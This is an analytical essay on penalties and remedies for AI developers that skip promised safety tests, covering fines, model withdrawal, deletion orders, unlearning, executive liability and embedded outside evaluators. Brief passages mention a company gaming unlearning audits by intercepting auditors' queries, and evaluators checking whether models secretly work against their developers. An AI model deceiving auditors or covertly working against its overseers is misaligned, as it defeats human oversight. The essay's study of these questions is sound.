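An enforcer can recover a company's profit from a violation by estimating it and asking a court to order the company to pay that amount. In American securities cases, the government needs only a reasonable approximation, and the defendant then has to show that the figure is too high. A similar rule would suit cases against AI developers, because nobody can measure exactly what an early launch was worth.

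The legal basis for recovering profits from a developer is patchy. SB 53 allows only a capped penalty, which is probably one reason California is seeking OpenAI's profits under its older Unfair Competition Law. The FTC recovered money in court for decades under a section of its founding statute, until the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the section does not allow it. In Europe, the GDPR and the AI Act's general article on penalties both list financial benefit as a factor in setting fines, but the AI Act's separate article on fines for makers of general-purpose models does not.

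Recovering the profit alone does not deter a company that usually escapes sanctions, which is why Company A's break-even fine was $600 million at a 25% chance of a sanction. None of the AI laws requires enforcers to scale fines to the chance of detection, although the AI Act's requirement that fines be "dissuasive" allows the European Commission to do so. A company would argue that being caught shows its chance of detection was high. How the breach came to light is some evidence of what that chance was. If an engineer leaked a document, the company could reasonably have expected to escape detection, but if the breach appeared in a report that the law required, it could not.

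Legal caps often keep fines too small to deter calculated violations, so it may be easier to raise the chance of detection through audits, access for outside evaluators, and rewards for whistleblowers.

Daily penalties suit ongoing violations. Company A gained $150 million in eight weeks, or about $2.7 million a day. Once an enforcer knows about the breach, the chance of a sanction is close to 100%, so a daily penalty only has to exceed that amount to make continuing unprofitable. It does not recover what the company earned before the enforcer noticed.

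Existing daily penalties are much smaller. A company that breaks an FTC order can owe a little over $50,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a new violation. One day's penalty is about 2% of Company A's daily gain. The AI Act is unclear about daily penalties. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but the article gives the Commission power to impose only fines. Daily penalties also fail against a company that doesn't expect to pay them, which was apparently the case with Clearview in the Netherlands.

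### Taking the model off the market

Restricting sales can cost a company far more than a fine. Suppose the untested model brings in half of Company A's revenue of $20 billion a year. If a regulator suspends sales of the model for the three weeks the test takes, Company A loses up to $580 million, almost as much as the largest fine the AI Act allows. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to its older models.

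Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If Europe provides a fifth of Company A's sales, a three-week suspension there would cost it about $115 million. The penalty for refusing is another fine with the same 3% cap. Company A could in theory pay both fines, $600 million in total, and go on selling a model that earns it $2 billion a year in Europe, though the Commission would presumably try to fine it again.

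The United States has no equivalent law for AI, but its government has already forced a model off the market. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an export-control directive that the Commerce Department issued on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from using that model and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored global access on July 1, after training a filter to block a known way around the safeguards.

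Nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a rule, so the directive was not a punishment. It shows that a government can act within days, but also that it can do so without publishing its order or disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to do so, including when the system may resume.

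Aviation offers a better example. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. They let each aircraft fly again once its operator had completed specified corrections. Regulators could likewise suspend Company A's model until it passes the test the company skipped. The company would then lose money each day it delayed the test, which reverses the incentive it had before launch.

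A restriction has to rest on evidence about the particular model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Milder restrictions can also fail, because the company itself carries them out. When a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen. The court found that Apple had designed the screen to discourage users and held the company in contempt. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case.

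Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt innocent customers, so regulators may hesitate to order it. A company that expects them to hesitate will not be deterred. If the company has published the model's weights, withdrawal comes too late, because anyone may have a copy.

### Model deletion at the Federal Trade Commission

Model deletion is best suited to violations involving unlawfully obtained data, because a company that only pays a fine and erases the data can keep a model that still benefits from it. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, reasoned that violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits", according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica and quotes Slaughter's view that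 its legal basis is the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation.

The FTC obtained the best-known orders through settlements, so the table describes what the agency or the Justice Department alleged, not what a court found.

| Company | Alleged conduct | What it had to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | Turned on face recognition without the consent it had promised to seek, and kept photos from closed accounts | The photos from closed accounts, face data it had created without consent, and models developed from users' photos | Consent before using face recognition; no fine |
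| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, without reasonable precautions | The images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | Five-year ban on face recognition |

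Everalbum's alleged conduct looks the most calculated. According to the FTC, the app turned face recognition on for everyone except users in three American states and the EU. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* identifies the states as Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had passed laws on biometric data. Offering a choice only where the law protected users suggests that someone at the company had compared the rules. The company owed no money unless it later broke the order, so having to delete its models was the main penalty.

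WW also had to pay because the law on children's privacy allows civil penalties for a first violation. Rite Aid's alleged failure to take precautions sounds more like incompetence, but the FTC still required deletion. The company also had to tell third parties to delete their copies, according to the FTC's announcement. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* summarizes the five-year ban, which prevented the company from buying another system. A ban is also easier to check than a deletion because inspectors can visit a store.

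In 2026 the FTC seems reluctant to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Mintz (2026) calls this the agency's first action under a White House instruction to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Three months later, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

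The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match. The agency alleged that OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to another company in 2014, contrary to its privacy policy, and that OkCupid and Match had then taken extensive steps to conceal this and obstruct the investigation. The FTC says the settlement forbids both companies to misrepresent their privacy practices. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the settlement lacks the compliance program that many earlier privacy orders required. OkCupid paid no fine because the agency had no authority to impose one for the alleged violations.

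The recipient, the AI company Clarifai, nevertheless deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion of the data to the FTC in April and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. By then it had held the photos for almost twelve years, and it did not answer Reuters' questions about how long it had used the models. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it required an education company to erase unnecessary records after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

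### Whether deletion works for a very large model

The FTC relies on companies to report their own compliance with deletion orders. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and Rite Aid had 45, and each had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied. Perez points out that an outsider cannot readily confirm such a claim, because a company can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derived model hard to recognize. A company that calculated its first violation may also calculate that it would gain by falsely reporting deletion, though the person who signs a false statement risks prison. The FTC could check storage records and interview engineers, but a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise to do so.

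Deleting a model becomes harder to justify as a proportionate remedy as models become more expensive to train. Suppose Company A saved $5 million by taking data without permission, then combined it with lawful data to train a model that cost $1 billion. Deleting the model would cost the company 200 times what it saved, even before any lost sales. In theory, deletion is a strong deterrent, because even a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected cost of $10 million, twice the saving. But a judge who has to tailor the remedy to the violation may refuse to order deletion, and the threat won't deter Company A if it expects every judge to refuse.

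Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, could be a more proportionate remedy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes it as, in principle, a cheaper and finer-grained alternative to deleting the whole model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a relatively easy-to-check method in which a developer trains several smaller models on separate parts of the data and drops the one trained on the unlawful part. The developer has to set this up before training, and a company planning to use unlawful data has little reason to do so.

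Other methods alter the finished model, and outsiders have trouble telling whether they worked. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable. A company could intercept an auditor's questions and return answers that would pass the audit without changing the model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven existing methods and found that none combined good forgetting, preserved ability, privacy and evidence that a user could check. The method it proposes does much better, but it depends on the developer running it honestly.

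Some lawyers and researchers doubt that unlearning should count as a remedy even if it works. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that filters or unlearns copied material to a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft. It argues that the material's value can persist in the weights, so a court may have to take away the developer's gains and sometimes act against the model itself. This argument assumes that unauthorized training infringes copyright, but Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. The point about gains still seems right where the training is unlawful, since a company that only has to remove the data if caught may have little to lose by using it.

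A compromise would be to make the company pay what the data was worth, multiplied to reflect the chance of detection, and to delete the model only if it depended mainly on unlawful data or the company concealed its source. The order would also need to come quickly, because developers replace their leading models every few months and an order that arrives three years later may destroy a model that nobody uses. The Everalbum order covered anything developed "in whole or in part" from the data. That wording might reach successor models, but it would make the proportionality problem worse. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that it is unclear how the FTC would treat a model that a company had already released openly.

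Deleting the model would make little sense as a remedy for Company A's skipped test. The company obtained nothing unlawfully, and if the model later passed the test, there would be no reason to destroy it.

### Making executives pay

Shareholders ultimately bear the cost of a fine, a suspension or a deleted model, though few of them had any say in the violation. This is a weak objection to recovering the profit, since shareholders gained from the violation and would only return to where they started. It is a stronger objection to a fine larger than the profit, which takes money from people who may not have known about the violation. The usual answer is that shareholders can replace directors who cost them money, but founders control some technology companies, and the other shareholders cannot vote them out.

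The more serious problem is that the person who made the decision may not care about the fine. If a Company A executive will get a $2 million bonus for launching on time and faces a 25% chance of a personal sanction, the sanction would have to cost the executive more than $8 million to remove the incentive. A fine on the company costs the executive almost nothing, especially if they have since changed jobs.

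Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Battle for our Souls*, argue that deterring deliberate misconduct requires liability for both the company and the individuals. Governments acting alone detect too few offenders, so the company needs a reason to find and report its own. Arlen and Kornhauser disagree with scholars who think the law can rely largely on expressing society's disapproval, because they think people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, and self-interest tends to win unless something at work brings the rule to mind. They conclude that disapproval deters only if individuals face a substantial risk of conviction and companies expect no profit from the misconduct. They based this theory on psychological research and did not test it on companies.

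SB 53 penalizes developers and the AI Act fines providers of general-purpose models, so an enforcer usually needs another law to penalize an executive. The FTC can sue executives who took part in a deceptive practice, or who knew of it and could have stopped it. In September 2025 it sued the maker of the Sendit app and its chief executive (Mufarrige 2026), alleging that they had unlawfully collected children's data and deceived users. Executives who lie to investigators can be prosecuted. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a data breach, and a judge sentenced him to probation.

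Personal liability can fail because the company reimburses the executive or buys insurance, though neither can cover a prison sentence or a ban from running a company. Personal liability can also lead executives to avoid learning anything incriminating. One solution to this second problem would be to have a named executive certify before each release that the company has run every test it promised. American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. If Company A's chief executive had to sign such a statement, "nobody told me" would be a poor defense, and the launch staff would have a reason to ask whether the test had happened.

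### What studies of penalties have found

Economists often treat the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it as interchangeable. For example, *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a mathematical model of audits of companies that must remove data from their models, finds that when fines are high and removal requests are numerous, an auditor may do best to inspect less as requests increase. Studies of firms suggest that managers respond differently to the size of a penalty than to the chance of receiving it.

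For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes. They asked each to imagine a home that continually failed six standards, and to estimate the chance that the government would find out. They then asked how likely each sanction was if the home did not fix the problems within a year, and how severe it would be. The federal sanctions all involved cutting or withholding government funding. They multiplied the answers to get each executive's expected penalty, and compared it with the compliance of the executive's own home, as measured by government records and the executive's own account.

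The expected penalty did not explain compliance. Executives who thought the government was likely to detect violations complied somewhat better on some measures, but how likely or severe they expected punishment to be made no difference. Deterrence also did not work significantly better on the people most likely to calculate, such as owners, heads of for-profit homes, and executives with a weak belief in the law.

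Braithwaite and Makkai chose nursing homes because the theory should work well there. A typical home had about forty employees and one person in charge, so a chief executive who feared a penalty could order staff to comply. But some executives admitted they were guessing at the probabilities. The study also compared executives who faced the same few sanctions, so it cannot show what would happen if a government introduced a much larger one.

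*OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990), a study of 6,842 American manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985, also found that the chance of a penalty and its size have different effects. Its results are consistent with Scholz's later report on workplace-safety fines, which were all small.

The evidence for raising penalties on repeat offenders is stronger. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the EPA enforces air pollution rules. The agency designates serious or repeat offenders as high-priority violators, who then face more inspections and larger fines until they fix the problem. One Texas refinery paid double for a pollution release because it was a high-priority violator, and it lost that status only after investing in better equipment.

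The study used more than 2.5 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate how burdensome the plants found fines, inspections and high-priority status. In a simulation without escalation, damage from pollution rose by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage the same, the EPA would have to impose 519% more in fines. In a draft, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) also found that making penalties for high-priority violators rise even more steeply would change little. These results all come from a model that assumes plants weigh future penalties against the cost of equipment. Braithwaite and Makkai could not find this kind of calculation in nursing homes.

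A penalty can also influence other companies. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills and found that when a state's regulators fined one mill for water pollution, other mills in the state reduced their violations almost as much as the fined mill did. This was apparently because of the regulator's reputation for being willing to fine. In later work they found that tougher enforcement led even mills that were already complying to cut their pollution further. Counting only the fined company's response can therefore greatly understate a fine's effect.

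These findings apply unevenly to AI developers. The effect on other companies is probably at least as strong, because there are only a few leading developers and each would learn of a rival's fine within hours. Certainty of detection probably matters too, but it may deter AI developers less than nursing homes. An AI developer's chief executive cannot watch thousands of employees, so fear of detection at the top may not reach the team that skips a test.

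Escalation is less suited to AI. The EPA inspects thousands of plants repeatedly, and the refinery's case lasted about two years. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, and its first violation might cause a disaster. A regulator may therefore have to begin with a heavier sanction when a developer skips a test for mass-casualty risks.

There is little evidence about very large penalties. Meta decided to verify advertisers in Taiwan after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, which suggests that a technology company responds to severity once a penalty is larger than the gain. This evidence comes from leaked documents and covers one company's choice in one market, but Meta's situation is closer to an AI developer's than a nursing home's is.

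### Keeping a reason to self-report

Harsh sanctions can discourage companies from admitting violations. Suppose Company A's directors discover the skipped test after launch. If they stay silent, the company faces a 25% chance of a $600 million fine, an expected cost of $150 million. They will report the violation only if reporting costs less than $150 million. But the company gained $150 million from the violation, so any penalty low enough to make them report it would also let the company profit by breaking the rule and then confessing.

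The enforcer can solve this by making silence more expensive. With a fine of $800 million, silence would cost $200 million on average. The enforcer could then charge a company that reported itself $160 million, which would keep reporting cheaper than silence and the violation unprofitable. However, the AI Act caps Company A's fine at $600 million, so the Commission would have to raise the chance of detection instead. At a 50% chance, a $600 million fine would make silence cost $300 million on average, and the $160 million charge would work.

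The example also suggests a limit on leniency. An enforcer can safely discount the part of a fine that exceeds the company's gain, but if it discounts the gain itself, a calculating company will plan to violate the law and then confess. Under SB 53's $1 million maximum, the problem hardly arises because Company A loses little whether it confesses or stays silent.

Executives facing personal liability have reason to stay silent, even when reporting a violation would save the company money. Directors who took no part in the violation should therefore decide whether to report it. An enforcer can also require the company to hand over evidence about the people responsible in exchange for a lower fine. The Justice Department already requires such evidence from companies that want full credit for cooperating.

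## Remedies for incompetence and good-faith disagreement

Suppose Company A skipped its biological-weapons test because the testing team had two vacancies and heard about the launch too late. If the company paid a fine, its directors would still have to work out who should run the test and how the launch staff would know whether it had been done. An enforcer can order the company to fix those problems, help it do so, and check the result. If the company instead skipped the test because it read its promise differently, the enforcer needs to settle what the promise means.

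### Corrective plans and technical help

A corrective plan lists the changes a company must make by set dates, under an order or a settlement. It is useful only if an outsider can check each change. A commitment to "strengthen safety culture", for example, is too vague for an inspector to check. Company A's plan might look like this.

| What Company A must do | Deadline | How the enforcer checks |
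|---|---|---|
| Run the skipped test on the released model | Day 21 | Reads the raw results and repeats part of the test |
| Give one named person the power to stop a launch | Day 30 | Interviews that person and the launch staff separately |
| Make its release software reject any model without a test result | Day 60 | Tries to release a dummy model that has none |
| Fill both vacancies and train the new staff | Day 120 | Watches them run the test |
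| Run every promised test on time | Months 6 to 24 | Compares test dates with launch dates, without warning |

These checks are meant to catch paper compliance, in which a company produces policies and training records but its staff work as before. Company A had already promised in writing to run the test, so another document would add little. An honest but disorganized company can also fall into paper compliance, because writing a policy feels like solving the problem.

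Which deadlines a company misses is also evidence of why it broke the rule. Specialists in biological weapons are scarce, so Company A might fill its vacancies late despite trying in good faith. Changing the release software is easy, so if the company did everything except that, the enforcer should suspect that someone wants to keep the option of launching without a test.

Some firms need advice more than deadlines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) funds free, confidential safety visits for small employers who request them. The consultants work separately from the inspectors and do not issue fines, but the employer must agree to correct any serious hazard they find. A similar service could help small AI developers. Even a rich developer might need technical help testing its models for weapons risks, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret.

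Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may not know about the risk either, or the risk may appear only when products from several suppliers work together. Ordering the business to train its staff would solve none of these problems. An enforcer could order a supplier to share what it knows, but someone would have to test the assembled system to find a risk that comes from the combination.

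### Cure periods

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general must notify a company of an alleged violation and cannot sue if the company fixes it within 60 days. The company must also send a written statement with evidence of the fix and change its internal policies to prevent another violation. Otherwise, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers incurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

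A cure period suits a company that made a mistake, but most of what the Texas act forbids private companies to do is intentional, such as building a system designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The cure period therefore mainly benefits companies accused of acting on purpose.

Colorado's privacy act gave companies 60 days to fix a violation if the authorities thought a fix was possible, but set this cure period to expire at the start of 2025. An expiry date makes sense for a new law, because companies may honestly misread it at first and have less excuse after a few years.

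A cure period can also let a calculating company violate a rule without penalty. If Company A received a notice two weeks after launching without its test, it could run the three-week test well within 60 days, pay nothing and keep its $150 million. Raising the chance of detection would not help, since the company would make the same profit even if the regulator caught it every time. The late test would also do nothing about the five weeks in which the public could use an untested model.

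The EPA has a better policy for companies that find and report their own violations. If a company corrects the problem, normally within 60 days, the agency can waive the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, but it reserves the right to collect what the company gained. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Under these terms, Company A could avoid the $450 million that an enforcer would add for deterrence. It would still owe the $150 million it gained, though a company that gained nothing from its mistake would owe nothing.

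### Monitors

A monitor often stays at a company for two or three years, long enough to see whether a corrective plan works. Under a typical American settlement, the company proposes candidates and pays the one prosecutors approve. The monitor reads internal documents, interviews staff, recommends changes and reports to the prosecutors. At Company A, a monitor could sit in on launch meetings and ask to see the test result.

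Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

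An outside assessor can also honestly approve a company's program while a serious violation goes on, if the assessor mainly checks whether the program exists and follows its own procedures. The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls had been effective from February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook has said it learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

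An enforcer can reduce both problems by choosing the monitor, paying them from money the company deposits in advance, and barring them from working for the company for some years afterwards.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave outside researchers access similar to a monitor's. They did so after that summer's incidents, but no court or regulator ordered it, so it was not a sanction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

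| Assessor | Company | Scope | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
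| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it publicly contradicted the company by saying it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a related assessment that METR published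 the same day, however, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

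The restriction on employees' statements would matter a great deal if an enforcer relied on such an assessor to learn who had warned whom before a launch. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Critics contrast this with Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

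By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader plan that covers training, evaluations and internal use. The right to complain may be one of the more valuable terms Apollo negotiated, because a company that narrows an assessment at least has to do so publicly.

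A month before METR's embedded work at Anthropic began, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government, and their agencies can restrict what a bank does. To turn these arrangements into a remedy, an enforcer would have to choose the assessor, set the term, get unredacted reports, and open the company's messages to inspection.

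Even then, an assessor could certify only some things with confidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature when researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. This is a strong objection to asking a monitor to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one to a monitor at Company A, who would only have to find out whether staff ran a test they had promised to run.

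### Whether the improvement lasts

The best evidence that outside checks improve compliance comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency used to inspect some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival. In a later study of randomly assigned federal inspections, they estimated that each one prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, about 9% of the total.

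Random selection makes these results unusually reliable, because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble. The results fit Scholz's view that enforcement draws managers' attention to hazards they had missed. But an inspection brings the threat of a fine as well as information, and the studies can't separate their effects.

The evidence on deferred prosecution agreements is weaker. Shirley (2023) studied the conduct, from 2003 to 2018, of American public companies that settled federal criminal cases. Some had signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements, and others had pleaded guilty, after which prosecutors generally have no further involvement. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in a company's chance of offending in a given year after its first settlement.

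| Outcome | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that the Justice Department later prosecuted | −14 | +2 | Yes |
| Regulatory violation | +7 | 0 | No |
| Regulatory violation, only companies prosecuted for financial crimes | +9 | +15 | No |

Companies that signed agreements were therefore less likely to face prosecution again, while those that pleaded guilty showed no such improvement. The study's abstract also concludes that companies with agreements were more likely to commit regulatory violations than those that pleaded guilty, but the study's tests don't support this. The gap could be due to chance, and among companies prosecuted for financial crimes, the increase in violations was, if anything, larger after guilty pleas.

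Shirley acknowledges that even the result on repeat prosecution is only an association. Prosecutors used agreements for 93 of the 111 financial cases but only 4 of the 34 environmental ones, so the study is partly comparing different kinds of crime. Companies with agreements were also much larger. Agreements that required a monitor were not followed by significantly fewer prosecutions than other agreements, but only 36 of the 127 required one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

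According to Shirley's summary, *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) found that companies had fewer regulatory violations during probation under a monitor, and more after it ended.

This rebound in violations after the monitor leaves is some evidence against inability as the cause. A company that broke rules because it didn't know how to follow them should have learned while the monitor was there. A company that starts breaking them again may have been able to comply all along and done so only while someone was watching.

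Violations can also return at incompetent companies after a monitor leaves. The monitor may have done work that the company should have learned to do, such as reminding the launch staff about each test, so the company never learned to do it. Managers may also have moved on to more urgent problems. Some of the apparent rebound may come from regulators inspecting less while they knew a monitor was present and returning to normal afterwards. Suppose, to use invented figures, that violations return at 70% of calculating companies and at 40% of the rest. An enforcer who put the chance of calculation at 30% should then raise it only to about 43% after seeing a rebound. The true rates would have to differ a great deal for a rebound to settle whether a company was calculating.

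The company's actions just before the relapse are more informative. If Company A dismissed its new testers a month after the monitor left, someone chose to give up the ability to run the test. Whether only the profitable violations came back is also useful evidence.

An enforcer can plan for a relapse by reducing the monitor's visits gradually and keeping the right to return unannounced for another year or two. Well before leaving, the monitor should also stop reminding staff about tests, to see whether they remember on their own.

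### When the company disagrees with the rule

A fine does little to clarify an unclear rule. If Company A pays $1 million without admitting anything, nobody learns whether a small revision of a model needs a new test. Company A may still believe that it doesn't, and a rival may make the same mistake. A court may also overturn the fine. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals, but canceled General Electric's fine because the company had not had fair notice of that reading.

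The most direct remedy is to write a clearer rule. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as a provider. They set the threshold at roughly one-third of the computing power used to train the original. A company can check this threshold before it starts work, but it can also stop just below it.

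When a company wrote the rule itself, the enforcer can ask the company to clarify it. OpenAI has called the wording of its own safety framework ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A regulator or court could require a developer in that position to state plainly which models need which safeguards before it releases another model. Judges could also discourage vague promises by interpreting them against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts.

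Regulators can answer questions before anyone breaks a rule. When a company describes its plans to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff can say in a "no-action letter" whether they would recommend enforcement. The agency publishes these letters, so other companies can learn from them. A similar procedure would also help an enforcer recognize good faith, because a company that plans to break a rule and claim confusion may avoid asking a question whose answer could remove that excuse.

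Some disagreements have to be settled by a judge. In a test case, the two sides can agree on the facts and ask a court only what the rule means, with a small penalty or none. This works best for questions that will keep coming up, because courts are slow. Clearview's challenge to the British regulator's jurisdiction was still unresolved more than four years after the regulator fined the company.

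Meanwhile, the company should follow the stricter reading under protest if the possible harm is serious. Company A would pay $4 million for the test and delay the launch by up to three weeks, which would cost about another $56 million. It could still argue in court that the test was unnecessary. If a company refuses even when complying would cost very little, the enforcer has some reason to doubt that it objects on principle.

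If the company is right that the rule fits badly, the enforcer can change the rule or grant an exception. OSHA can give an employer a permanent variance if the employer proves that its own method protects workers as well as the official standard. Company A might similarly show that a shorter test is enough for minor revisions.

Agencies can also negotiate a whole rule with the companies it will cover, hoping to avoid lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) found that this had not saved the EPA time or reduced litigation. Negotiation also lets a calculating company try to weaken the rule for its own benefit. The regulator should therefore publish the company's evidence, let rivals and independent experts challenge it, and offer the same exception to every developer that meets the same conditions.

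## Choosing a response when the cause is uncertain

An enforcer usually has to act before it is sure why a company broke a rule. In the worked example, the chance that Company A had calculated its violation was 79% if the enforcer had the lawyer's memo and 39% if it did not. To choose a response in either case, the enforcer also has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose that treating a deliberate violator leniently does 60 units of harm, because the company keeps its gain, skips the next test and shows its rivals that skipping tests is profitable. Treating an incompetent company harshly does 40, because a fine doesn't teach anyone to run the test and makes staff less willing to admit mistakes. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio of the two harms matters. If p is the probability that the violation was deliberate, leniency does 60 × p units of harm on average and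 harshness does 40 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 40 ÷ (60 + 40), or 40%, so a harsh response does less harm on average when p is above 40%.

If the enforcer has the memo, it should sanction Company A at once. Without the memo, the two responses are almost equally bad, and a small change in either invented number would reverse the choice. In that case, the enforcer can do better by ordering the company to run the test and repair its release process by set dates, and sanctioning it only if it misses a date it could easily have met. Suppose 40% of calculating companies would miss such a date, compared with 10% of the others.

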